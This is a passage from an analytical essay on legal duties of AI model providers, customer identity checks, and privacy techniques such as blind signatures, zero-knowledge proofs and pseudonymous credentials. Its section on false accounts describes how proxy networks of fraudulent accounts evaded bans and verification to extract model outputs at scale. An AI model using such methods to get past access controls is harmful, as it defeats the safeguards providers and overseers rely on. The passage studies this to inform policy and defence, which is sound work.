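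In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court borrowed the idea of wilful blindness from criminal law and set two conditions for it. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable, and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A provider that sells private inference to hospitals because they have to protect patients probably does not meet these conditions. It knows that some customer will misuse the service, but it has no belief about any particular one. If the provider's staff had instead received three alerts about the impostor's account and responded by moving it to a service with the checks switched off, that would look much more like wilful blindness.

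What a provider knows about a user can also expose it to liability where no reporting statute applies. OpenAI closed an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025 for breaking its rules on violent content. It did not tell the police, because it judged that the conversations did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. Van Rootselaar returned with a second account, and in February 2026 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province, a school district and private plaintiffs are now suing OpenAI for negligence, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

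The case gives providers an uncomfortable incentive not to read conversations, since a company that had never read them would be harder to sue for failing to pass them on. A provider that runs private inference with a misuse check might have only an alert with a category and a severity, and have to decide whether to call the police about a person whose words it could not read. American law would let it disclose the text of a conversation in an emergency, but it would not have the text.

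### Duties to monitor, and powers to weaken encryption

A duty to monitor is harder to reconcile with private inference, because the provider must examine everyone's text to find the few who misuse the service. China already requires such monitoring. The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing general monitoring duties on online intermediaries, but it is unclear how far this protects a company whose own model writes the answers.

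Britain has the strongest power to limit companies' use of encryption among Western democracies. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, ministers can serve a technical capability notice, a secret order that can require a company to keep the ability to remove encryption applied by it or on its behalf. In February 2025, after the press reported that Apple had received such a notice, Apple withdrew a setting in Britain that let only the user hold the keys to their cloud backups. The American director of national intelligence said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but newspapers reported a new one in October, limited to British users' data.

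The UK's Investigatory Powers Act defines "telecommunications operator" broadly enough that it might cover a model provider. If so, a hospital that encrypts stored records with its own keys could reasonably argue that the provider did not apply the encryption. Private inference looks more exposed, because the provider designs and runs the encrypted service. A 2024 amendment also lets ministers require some operators to tell the government before making changes that would reduce its access. A provider under this requirement might have to notify the Home Office before launching private inference.

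Other European measures target messaging. Britain's Online Safety Act lets the regulator Ofcom require services to use accredited technology to find child abuse material, including in private messages, but the government said in 2023 that Ofcom would not use the power until suitable technology existed. The European Commission proposed compulsory scanning orders in 2022. The European Parliament's position excluded end-to-end encrypted services, and in November 2025 the member states dropped compulsory scanning from theirs. The Commission has also promised a technology roadmap on police access to encrypted data. None of these measures yet requires a model provider to read prompts, but a government could extend any of them.

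### Duties to keep text or hand it over

The sharpest conflict arises when a court or government demands the text of users' conversations. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles, wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. In May 2025, the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve conversation logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025) treats this as the first in a series of orders on AI data.

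OpenAI normally deletes such content after 30 days. According to The Decoder, the order applied to ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and to API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It covered chats that users had already deleted. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, clarified on 27 May that ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt. Traffic under zero data retention (ZDR) was also unaffected because, according to OpenAI's notice to customers, the company had never stored those prompts and answers.

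If the hospital's staff had pasted letters into a Team account, OpenAI would have had to keep them despite its deletion policy, whereas under ZDR it would have had nothing to keep. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* (2025) described organisations rushing to sign ZDR agreements after a district judge, Sidney Stein, affirmed the order in June. OpenAI's obligation to save new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the data it had already set aside.

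The publishers then asked for 120 million of those logs as evidence, OpenAI offered 20 million, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI tried to limit the sample to conversations that a keyword search linked to the publishers' works, but both judges refused. According to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), they thought unrelated conversations might show whether ChatGPT's answers substitute for journalism, which bears on OpenAI's fair use defence. Judge Stein called users' privacy interests sincere, but thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order addressed them. He also distinguished ChatGPT users from people on a wiretap, because the users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

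In July 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting logs (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI replied in August that it had not violated a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case needed a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). A provider may therefore have to hand over the logs it keeps, and it risks sanctions if it deletes them at the wrong time. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer, told Bloomberg Government that a company that cared about privacy would not collect so much in the first place (*OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*).

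A ZDR agreement is not a complete defence, though. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered a file-sharing website to start saving server data that it had held only briefly in memory. A court could reason the same way about prompts that pass unencrypted through a provider's machines. That reasoning would be much harder to apply to private inference, because the provider would first have to rebuild the service to read the text.

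Police demands raise a further problem because investigators can trace a prompt back to a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes an online suspect who told an undercover investigator that he had asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify the account behind that prompt. If police found one of the impostor's prompts in a notebook, they could seek a similar warrant, but with ZDR or private inference the provider could not search for the prompt.

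American law generally lets companies design their systems so that they cannot answer police demands for user data. Pfefferkorn notes that demands to identify the phones near a crime scene grew to more than a quarter of the American warrants Google received, until Google changed how it stored location data and could no longer answer them.

The Stored Communications Act may not help a provider much once users' conversations are part of a lawsuit. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the Tumbler Ridge conversations onto the public record, with weapons instructions and one name redacted. OpenAI had relied partly on the act in seeking to keep them sealed. The news aggregator HeadTopics' *Judge Orders Release of ChatGPT Logs in Tumbler Ridge Shooting Case* reports that the judge found OpenAI had not shown that the act applied to ChatGPT in this context. That finding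 weighs against Pfefferkorn's reading, though the ruling concerned the publication of court filings, not police access.

Orders like these can also put a provider in conflict with European law. Under the GDPR, a foreign court order justifies sending personal data abroad only if it rests on an international agreement. Otherwise, the transfer needs another lawful ground. An American court could therefore order a provider to keep chats that European law requires it to delete.

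### Lu's constitutional argument

In *Compute Monitoring*, a student note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that the Constitution probably bars the US government from simply requiring providers to decrypt text. She is writing about cloud companies whose customers train models, but most of her reasoning also applies to companies that run models. Her argument under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, has four premises.

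1. A company that searches its customers' data because the government requires it may be acting as the government's agent. This matters because the Fourth Amendment does not restrict private searches. Several appeals courts have allowed voluntary scanning for child abuse material, since the companies had business reasons for it. A Sixth Circuit ruling of 2020 distinguished a duty to report known material from a duty to scan. Lu thinks a company forced to open content that it had designed its service not to see would struggle to claim a business reason.
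2. Customers who encrypt their data have a reasonable expectation of privacy in it. Lu compares encryption to locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees and compares it to writing in a foreign language, which does not stop police from translating. The reply is that anyone can learn a language, while a well-made key keeps out everyone who does not have it.
3. Customers do not lose this expectation by putting the encrypted data on someone else's computer. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a third party. Lu accepts that this covers usage logs and payment records, but not encrypted content.
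4. Accepting a company's terms of service does not necessarily amount to consent. Courts disagree about this, but the large cloud companies' terms promise customers control over their data, and none announces that the company will monitor content for the police.

If the premises hold, compelled access is a search, for which the government ordinarily needs a warrant.

The third-party doctrine was the most obvious threat to this argument when Lu wrote. The Supreme Court developed it in cases about bank records in 1976 and dialled telephone numbers in 1979, which is one reason bank-style KYC has faced few Fourth Amendment problems. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend the doctrine to a phone company's records of where a customer had been, because these records revealed so much and customers did not share them in any ordinary sense.

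In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), decided by six votes to three, the Supreme Court went further and protected even about two hours of location data that users had chosen to let Google collect. It compared the data to emails and documents, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even on Google's servers. A prompt resembles a document far more closely than a location record does. Private inference should further strengthen the customer's privacy claim, because the provider never sees the text.

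However, the ruling formally concerned location, and the Court did not overrule the older cases. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. A court might treat chatbot prompts the same way, though *Chatrie* makes that harder. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) predicts stronger protection for stored material the more a user treats it as their own or the more it reveals about them. Neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* would have helped the users whose chats went to the New York Times, since the Fourth Amendment restrains governments, not private parties such as the publishers.

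The first premise now looks like the weak one, at least for model providers. Cloud companies do not publicly claim to inspect what their customers train, but OpenAI and Anthropic already run misuse classifiers for their own reasons and tell customers so. A government that required them to continue could argue it was only endorsing existing practice. Lu's argument is strongest against a law that made a provider break into a service it had deliberately designed so that it could not see customers' data.

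Even then, the Constitution forbids only unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules in 1974, and a government would cite that decision to defend a narrow duty on AI companies. The constitutional argument is against access to every customer's text in the hope of finding the impostor, and it does not protect the impostor from an ordinary warrant based on evidence.

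Lu also discusses material that software flags but no employee has viewed. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits have held that police searched further than the company had when they opened such material without a warrant, while the Fifth and Sixth have allowed it. The question arises in private inference because the provider may receive an alert but cannot read the text behind it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit, so police there would probably need a warrant to open the hospital's records after an alert.

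Her second argument rests on the First Amendment, which also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts usually let the government require businesses to disclose plain facts, such as a customer's name or the length of a training run. They look more closely at requirements to make contestable judgments, such as whether a model could be used maliciously. Lu thinks an order to write decryption software would be even harder to defend.

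Lu reasons that courts have recognised code as speech and that encryption expresses a company's commitment to privacy, so an order to break it would make the company contradict itself. The government would then have to show that the order was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu doubts that it could, because a general backdoor would expose everyone's data, while the people most determined to hide theirs could still encrypt it themselves. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted software to unlock a killer's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and the court never settled the question.

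This argument is weaker than the one about searches. The best-known rulings that encryption code is speech concerned academics who wanted to publish it, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew the most famous of them. Courts also distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function. Since 1994, federal law has required telephone companies to make their networks capable of wiretaps, although they don't have to decrypt calls when only the customer has the key. Congress could also avoid ordering anyone to write code by forbidding providers to sell powerful models through a service they cannot monitor, and a company could comply by withdrawing private inference. Lu's objection to compelled code would not fit that law well, though her concern about privacy would remain.

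### The Cato Institute's case against broad KYC

Lu considers what the government may require, while the Cato Institute considers whether a broad KYC duty for AI would be worth having. Its November 2026 essay breaks the case for KYC into eight premises and disputes all but the first. Most of the objections concern monitoring and reporting, and only a few apply to a simple identity check.

1. Americans may generally do business freely, and companies and customers decide what records to keep. Cato accepts this as the starting point.
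2. Some kinds of transaction carry a heightened risk of crime. Cato doubts that regulators could separate dangerous cyber work from routine security testing, and expects innovators to avoid the field if they try. A regulator could attach the duty to a model or a level of access and leave the type of work out of it. Cato's own exception, for partners with early access to the most capable systems, works this way.
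3. Other ways of reducing the risk are inadequate. Cato wants governments to test tougher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger cybersecurity first. These are good ideas, but penalties deter only people who expect to be caught, and investigators often need an account holder's identity to catch them. Hospitals can also improve their defences while providers check customers.
4. Reducing the risk requires knowing more about the customer. Cato points to the bank reports, which Congress tried to prune in 1994 and criticised again in 2001 for interfering with law enforcement. It expects AI companies facing penalties to flag every borderline case too. This is a serious objection to mandatory suspicion reports. It is weaker against identity records that stay with the provider until someone brings a warrant or subpoena.
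5. Companies can detect the risky transactions precisely. Cato answers that honest firms will describe their work truthfully and criminals will copy them, so the checks will select for candour. That is true of the impostor on the first attempt. But an identity check also makes a ban harder to evade, and in the Tumbler Ridge case a banned user simply opened another account.
6. Detection will not collect unnecessary information or misuse it. Cato warns that logs from thousands of customers would form a map of their unpatched weaknesses, ready for a thief. It notes that banks must keep their records for five years and fears that AI logs would move the same way. This is its strongest objection to ordinary logging. Customer-held keys and private inference are the best answer to it, since they let the provider run checks without holding a readable archive, but copies of passports remain worth stealing.
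7. Detection will lead to enforcement. Cato notes that an American subpoena carries little weight with criminals in many foreign countries. A provider can still close a foreign attacker's account without asking a court, which at least forces the attacker to find another way in.
8. Enforcement will serve the common interest. Cato expects stretched agencies to pursue startups instead of difficult targets, and fears that the law might turn AI companies into deputies, as the Treasury can do with banks. Thresholds can spare small firms, as California's incident law does in part. The fear of deputies runs into Lu's first premise, because a company that the government openly makes its agent must respect the Fourth Amendment when it searches.

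## Verifying a customer's identity without linking it to prompts

In an ordinary identity check, the provider attaches a verified name to an account, and every later request arrives under that account. Anthropic and OpenAI both use this method and have extended it considerably since early 2025. Linking the name to the requests is convenient but not necessary. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have known how one party can check a person's identity and another can rely on the result without learning who the person is.

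### What Anthropic and OpenAI check

Anthropic's document and selfie checks began for some consumer accounts in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says the company may ask users to verify when they open certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. It doesn't name the capabilities, so users can't easily predict when they will have to show ID. Someone verifying an organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number.

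Persona collects the ID and selfie and keeps them on its own systems. Anthropic is the data controller, so it decides how Persona uses the data and for how long. Anthropic's staff can open a record through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but the company says it does not copy the images. Someone who broke into Anthropic's prompt storage would therefore not find the ID images there. But Anthropic can still link a customer's identity to their prompts whenever it chooses, and it says it will hand over identity data in response to valid legal process.

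OpenAI introduced its check on organisations in April 2025, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now describes a business check, which covers the organisation's official records and may include risk screening, and a separate identity check, which covers a person's ID and possibly a selfie. A person may verify only one account or organisation, which is stricter than the earlier limit of one organisation per document every 90 days. Applicants who fail keep the access they already had, and OpenAI staff cannot override the result manually.

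Both companies require a physical document and do not accept mobile driving licences or other digital IDs. This makes sense if the check consists of photographing a card, but digital IDs are the best documents for proving a single fact about their holder.

### Vetted access for security work

The most thorough checks are for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published in February, introduced a programme that checks who is asking, because the prompt alone often doesn't show whether the user is a defender or an attacker. By April the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents KYC as an objective criterion that lets the company avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets to defend themselves.

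The programme is now called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* sets out what an organisation goes through.

1. It submits an intake form.
2. Persona emails the organisation's contact to carry out a "Know Your Business" check.
3. OpenAI makes its own checks of eligibility and suitability.
4. OpenAI approves a tier. Daybreak Blue is for internal defensive work. Daybreak Red is for advanced, authorised security work, and the GPT-6 Cyber model needs a further approval.
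5. An administrator switches on access for particular users or projects.

In step 3, OpenAI considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity. These criteria require more judgment than a passport check and are less objective than the April announcement suggested.

Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan and use a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves the user's presence at login. The secret inside the device must be impossible to copy. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline for existing members as 1 September, but OpenAI now gives 1 October. A user who removes the last qualifying key can lose access and must then repeat the identity check. OpenAI also found a technical error in its verification process, removed some individual Daybreak Blue users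 and asked them to apply again.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals can get only the lowest, and Anthropic reviews every new organisation applying for the highest with the US government. Anthropic also wants customers to stop using API keys, the long passwords that software uses to reach a model, because anyone who copies a key can use it. Customers in the lowest tier have until 15 December 2026 to stop using them, and until then their keys expire every seven days.

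Neither company treats a verified identity as a reason to stop monitoring. Anthropic's programme requires data retention by default, although customers with an exemption can use zero data retention (ZDR) for now. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on "no-visibility uses" such as ZDR, and Daybreak Red projects with ZDR now generally need OpenAI's automated misuse check. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, notes that Persona also processes the ID photos for OpenAI's programme. Persona therefore checks documents for both companies, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

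### False accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed public account of how people get around these controls. In it, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

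The companies allegedly bought access from commercial proxy services, which resell it through large networks of false accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Fraudsters most often opened accounts through programmes for students, security researchers and startups, so Anthropic tightened verification there.

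Fortune (2026) reported all this as an allegation, and none of the three companies had responded when TechInformed covered the story. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and used the same post to argue for export controls. But OpenAI also told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The evidence predates Anthropic's consumer ID checks, so it shows how easily people opened false accounts before those checks but is of little use for judging how well passports and selfies would have stopped them.

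Anthropic attributed the accounts mainly through information that accompanied their prompts. It compared internet addresses and request metadata, and in some cases traced the metadata to particular researchers. It also found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. A system that separated identity from prompts would remove many of these clues.

### The customer's customer

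The hospital may never deal with the model provider. It might buy its letter-writing tool from a software firm that runs Claude through Amazon's cloud. Amazon would then know who pays the cloud bill, the software firm would know the hospital, and the hospital would know which doctor is typing. Other firms sell gateways, services that pass requests from many customers to several models. In April, OpenAI said that on third-party platforms it may have less information about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

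Providers try to shorten this chain for cyber work but largely leave it alone for ordinary models. Daybreak customers may use it only for their own internal security and may not pass third parties' requests through it. A customer who reaches Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock platform still needs OpenAI's approval. Anthropic requires cloud customers to link their Amazon, Google or Microsoft account to a verified Anthropic account, which includes completing a step inside the cloud account to prove they control it.

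Anthropic also distinguishes between managed services and products. In a managed service, the security firm's staff use the model and the client receives only a finished report or corrected code. Firms can apply to offer a managed service, and a named company officer must sign off. In a product, the client's staff use something built on the model. Anthropic is not yet accepting applications for products. This distinction is sensible because a provider that approves a managed service still knows whose staff write the prompts.

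Customers of unauthorised resellers also may not get the model they paid for. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) cites a study by Zhang and colleagues of "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer official models. Tests that identify a model from its behaviour failed to confirm the claimed model in 45.83% of checks. A failed check doesn't prove that the reseller substituted a cheaper model, since the reseller's own settings could also alter the answers. But a hospital that used such a service would be sending patients' letters to a company nobody had verified.

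### Separating the check from the use

With anonymous credentials, an issuer checks the customer's identity and a service relies on that check. *Anonymous credentials*, a Cryptography Engineering primer by the cryptographer Matthew Green, explains that the issuer usually identifies the user in the ordinary way and that the anonymity begins afterwards. For a model provider, the issuer might be a company like Persona, a government or the hospital itself. The issuer and the service can also be the same company, because a well-designed credential prevents it from linking its identity records to its usage records.

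A credential goes through four stages.

- Issue. The user passes a check, and the issuer signs a credential without seeing the final version of it.
- Presentation. The user shows the credential with a request, and the service checks the issuer's signature.
- Spending. If the credential is a single-use token, the service adds it to a list of spent tokens and refuses it the next time.
- Revocation. If the user misbehaves, the issuer stops issuing tokens, or the service refuses the credential.

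Revoking one user's tokens is difficult because the issuer cannot tell which unspent tokens are theirs. It can only refuse to issue more and wait for the old ones to expire, so a careful issuer hands out small batches that last a few days.

The best-known deployment is Privacy Pass, which lets people solve fewer CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. As Chainbound's *Private API Credits* explains, someone who solves a puzzle gets a batch of signed tokens from the internet company Cloudflare and later uses them instead of solving more puzzles. Cloudflare can verify its own signature but cannot tell who received a given token. Chainbound applies the same method to prepaid credits for software services. A hospital could pay for 10,000 requests by bank transfer, receive 10,000 tokens and attach one to each request. When a request arrived, the provider would know only that someone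 had paid for it.

### A blind signature in small numbers

The simplest way to issue such tokens is with a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s. The issuer signs a disguised number, and the user then removes the disguise without invalidating the signature.

Suppose the issuer's public key is n = 3233 and e = 17, and its private key is d = 2753. All arithmetic is modulo 3233, so only the remainder after dividing by 3233 counts. The issuer signs a number by raising it to the power 2753. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the power 17, which undoes the signing.

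1. The user's device picks a random token, 65.
2. It picks a second random number, the blinding factor 7, and multiplies the token by 7^17. Modulo 3233, 7^17 is 2369, and 65 × 2369 gives 2034. This is the blinded token.
3. The user shows a passport and sends 2034. The issuer checks the passport, computes 2034^2753, and returns the result, 883.
4. The device divides 883 by 7. In this arithmetic, that means multiplying by 462, because 7 × 462 = 3234, which leaves a remainder of 1. The result is 588, the unblinded signature.
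5. The user later sends the service 65 and 588. The service computes 588^17 mod 3233, gets 65, and accepts the token.

Signing undoes the power of 17, so when the issuer raises 65 × 7^17 to the power 2753, it gets 7 times the signature on 65. The user can then remove the disguise by dividing out the 7.

The issuer's file links the passport to 2034 and 883, while the service's file contains 65 and 588. Comparing the files doesn't show whether these records belong to the same user, because the issuer's numbers also fit other tokens. If the user had picked token 1752 and blinding factor 2058, the issuer would still have received 2034 and returned 883. Practically every token has a blinding factor that gives the same result, so even unlimited computing power could not reveal which token the user chose.

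The example leaves out two protections. Anyone can factor 3233 into 53 × 61 and work out the private key, so real keys have more than 600 digits. A cheat could also forge a token by choosing the signature first. Raising 2 to the power 17 gives 1752 modulo 3233, so 2 is a valid signature on token 1752, even though the issuer never signed it. Real systems prevent this by hashing the token before signing, because a cheat can't find a token whose hash fits a signature chosen in advance.

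The cryptography also does not stop a dishonest issuer from using a different signing key for each user and then recognising users by which key matches their signature. The usual remedy is to make the issuer publish one key for everybody. A transparency log suits this well, because users can check that they all see the same key.

### Proving an age or a country

A blind token proves that its holder passed some check. A provider may want to know something more specific, such as whether the user is an adult or lives in a country it serves. A zero-knowledge proof lets the user prove such a fact without revealing anything else. The basic version, which Claus Schnorr published in 1989, proves that a person knows a secret number.

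For example, in arithmetic modulo 23 with base 2, a user whose secret is 7 has the public number 2^7 mod 23, which is 13.

1. The user picks a random number, 4, and sends 2^4 = 16.
2. The service replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The user answers with 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. Exponents repeat every 11 steps here, so 25 becomes 3.
4. The service checks that 2^3 equals 16 × 13^3 modulo 23. Both sides are 8, so it accepts.

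The random 4 keeps the answer from revealing the secret. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare a valid answer only by guessing the challenge in advance, which is practically impossible with the much larger numbers real systems use.

Age proofs build on the same technique. The issuer signs a credential that contains the birth date and a secret key stored on the user's phone. The phone then proves that it holds a credential with a valid signature, that it knows the key, and that the user's age minus 18 is not negative. To prove that the difference is not negative, the phone writes it in binary, hides each digit, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the difference, which would be impossible for a negative number. To prove residence, the phone shows that the hidden country is on a permitted list. The service learns that the user is at least 18 or lives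 in the EU, but doesn't see a birth date, name or address.

Google added zero-knowledge age proofs to its Wallet app in 2025. The proofs start from a digital ID, a type of document that Anthropic and OpenAI do not accept.

Persona's *Double-Blind Verification* (2026) describes a different arrangement, called Relay, that limits what Persona itself learns. A company that checks ages for many websites could build a record of which sites people visit. By Persona's own account, a client using Relay obtains credentials from Persona while logged in and redeems them anonymously, so Persona can count and bill for each check but cannot tell which client it was for. Relay covers age, while Anthropic and OpenAI still describe ordinary document checks.

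Government documents don't show many useful facts about customers, such as whether someone works in computer security. In *πCreds*, Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues (2026) say that verifiable credentials outside central control have seen little use, and propose having a language model produce them. The model reads data from the user's existing accounts, such as email, health records or code, and certifies a conclusion without revealing the data. In one test, it certified people's expertise about products from their financial records. The paper also identifies two dangers. Users can tamper with their records to mislead the model, and someone who chooses the model with bad intentions can make an innocent-looking credential leak private facts. Tampering would worry a provider, because the impostor from the first section could easily fake a few months of convincing security work.

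### Relays, and what the text gives away

An unlinkable token gives little privacy to a user who collects and spends it from the same internet address. A relay hides that address from the service by forwarding requests for many users. In the strongest arrangement, the user encrypts the request so that the relay sees the address but not the content, while the service sees the content and the relay's address. This separation lasts as long as the relay and the service don't pool their records. Apple combines an outside relay with blind-signature tokens for the Siri requests it processes in its own cloud.

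Commercial services such as Duck.ai offer a simpler version that works with models from the big providers. A proxy removes the user's IP address and other identifying details from the prompt, then sends it to the provider through its own account. Users have to trust the proxy's operator not to keep their prompts. The Open Anonymity Project calls the general idea "unlinkable inference", and its founders describe the project in Brave's *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*.

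*SharedRequest* (2026) reduces what the intermediary can see. Each user encrypts the private parts of a request with the provider's key, so the intermediary can read only the general instruction, such as "summarise this letter". It groups similar requests from different users, adds decoys, and shuffles everything before passing it on. The users share the cost of the decoys.

An anonymising proxy looks to a provider much like the resellers that Anthropic blames for the copying campaigns, because both use one or more accounts to send traffic from people the provider cannot identify. The provider has little reason to treat the proxy differently unless the proxy checks its users and can cut off individual users.

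Removing a customer's name and address still leaves the prompt. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could recognise its customers after they switched to an anonymous service. They collected more than 175,000 real conversations from over 25,000 users, some with ChatGPT-type models and some with coding assistants. Identifying details had already been filtered out, and the median conversation contained only about 50 words from the user.

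The researchers sorted each collection by date, then treated the older three quarters as the provider's records and the newest quarter as anonymous traffic. An embedding model turned each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The simplest attack attributed each anonymous conversation to the user who wrote the most similar known one. With the threshold set so that the attack wrongly matched at most 10% of users who weren't in the records, it correctly identified at least one conversation for 50–75% of coding users and up to about 10% of general chat users.

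The coding result rests on only about 30 people, so the exact share could easily change with a larger group. The test is also lenient because it requires only one correct match per person, and a provider that acted on the attack's matches would wrongly name up to one stranger in ten. But one match may be enough to identify someone whose other conversations are easy to connect with it. Programmers are probably identifiable because they return to the same project for weeks. A hospital might be identifiable too, because its letters repeat the same clinics and phrases.

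Pham and colleagues tested two tools that rewrite prompts, one that changes style and another that replaces names and removes quirks such as unusual capitalization, but neither weakened the attack much. Only hiding the text, as private inference does, prevents the attack entirely.

### Linking sessions and banning users

A fully unlinkable token keeps the provider from seeing that two requests came from the same user. If the impostor attached a fresh token to each request, the provider could not tell whether the three parts of the attack came from one person. It could refuse a bad request, but it could not block the sender's later requests on that basis.

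Anthropic would still have noticed variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times, because it could detect the repetition without knowing who sent the prompts. But it would have had no accounts to close and no shared payment details to help identify the senders.

Pseudonyms restore most of this. The user's device combines its secret key with the name of the service, for instance by hashing the two together, and proves in zero knowledge that it did so with a valid credential. The resulting pseudonym is the same every time the user returns to Anthropic, but different from the one they use at OpenAI. Privacy Guides (2025) quotes Chaum's claim that even a "conspiracy of all organizations" could not link a person's pseudonyms. His proof covers only the cryptography, so the person's writing style could still link them.

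If the issuer also allows only one credential per person, a banned user can't open a second account. But all of a user's conversations are then linked under one pseudonym, so mentioning an employer and a street in one conversation can identify the user in all of them.

Several designs fall between these extremes. In one, the device includes the month in the hash, so the pseudonym changes every month. Another limits how often a person can use the service. The device hashes its secret with the date and a counter, and proves that the counter is between 1 and, say, 50. The first 50 requests each day look unrelated. The 51st has to reuse a counter, which produces a value the service has already seen, so the service refuses it.

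A provider can ban a user without linking their other sessions. At each login, the user proves in zero knowledge that none of the sessions on the provider's blocklist are theirs. Cryptographers published such a scheme in 2007, but in that version the work for each login grows with the length of the list, which is a problem for a service that bans thousands of accounts. The provider also has to spot a bad session before it can ban the user, and it may see nothing bad in any single session.

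| Design | Linking sessions | Banning a user | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary verified account | Yes | Yes | Provider can attach a name to everything |
| Stable pseudonym, one per person | Yes | Yes | One slip identifies the whole record |
| Pseudonym that changes monthly | Within a month | Until the month ends | One slip identifies a month |
| Daily rate limit | No | Only through the issuer or a blocklist | Text can still identify the user |
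| Unlinkable single-use tokens | No | Only by refusing new tokens | Text can still identify the user |

A stable pseudonym is probably the best fit for powerful models. It lets a provider's misuse teams do nearly everything they now do with an account, without exposing the customer's passport to anyone who obtains only the provider's logs. For ordinary questions to weaker models, rate-limited tokens seem sufficient, since the provider needs only payment and some protection against bots.

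Real services need several credentials at once. Phreeli, an American phone carrier, found that plain Privacy Pass works when one proof unlocks one service, but a carrier needs separate proofs of identity and payment for opening an account and activating a SIM card. In 2025 it introduced a variant with two linked passes. Phreeli's *Double-Blind Armadillo* describes how blinded tokens and relays that send requests in batches keep identity, payment and phone use in separate systems. This is the company's own account, but it shows a business with identity records and monthly bills trying to keep them separate from customers' activity. A model provider has a similar mix of identity checks, payments and products.

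### Resale

Anonymity makes it less risky for a verified customer to sell their credential, because nobody can trace the buyer's requests back to the seller. Three defences reduce the problem. Rate limits make each credential less valuable, since a buyer who wants 13 million exchanges would need many credentials. Hardware keys, like those OpenAI requires for individual Daybreak users, prevent the seller from copying the secret and selling it many times. An issuer can also tie a credential to something the holder would not want to hand over, such as the key to a bank account.

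None of these measures stops a seller who keeps the key and forwards other people's prompts, as the proxy networks already do with ordinary accounts. Anthropic noticed those networks because it could compare accounts. With stable pseudonyms, it could still compare the timing and content of prompts across accounts, but relays would hide the network addresses.

### Conditional unmasking

Some systems keep users anonymous unless a stated condition is met. Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor proposed one for digital cash in 1988. Each coin encodes the spender's identity so that one payment doesn't reveal it, but spending the same coin twice does.

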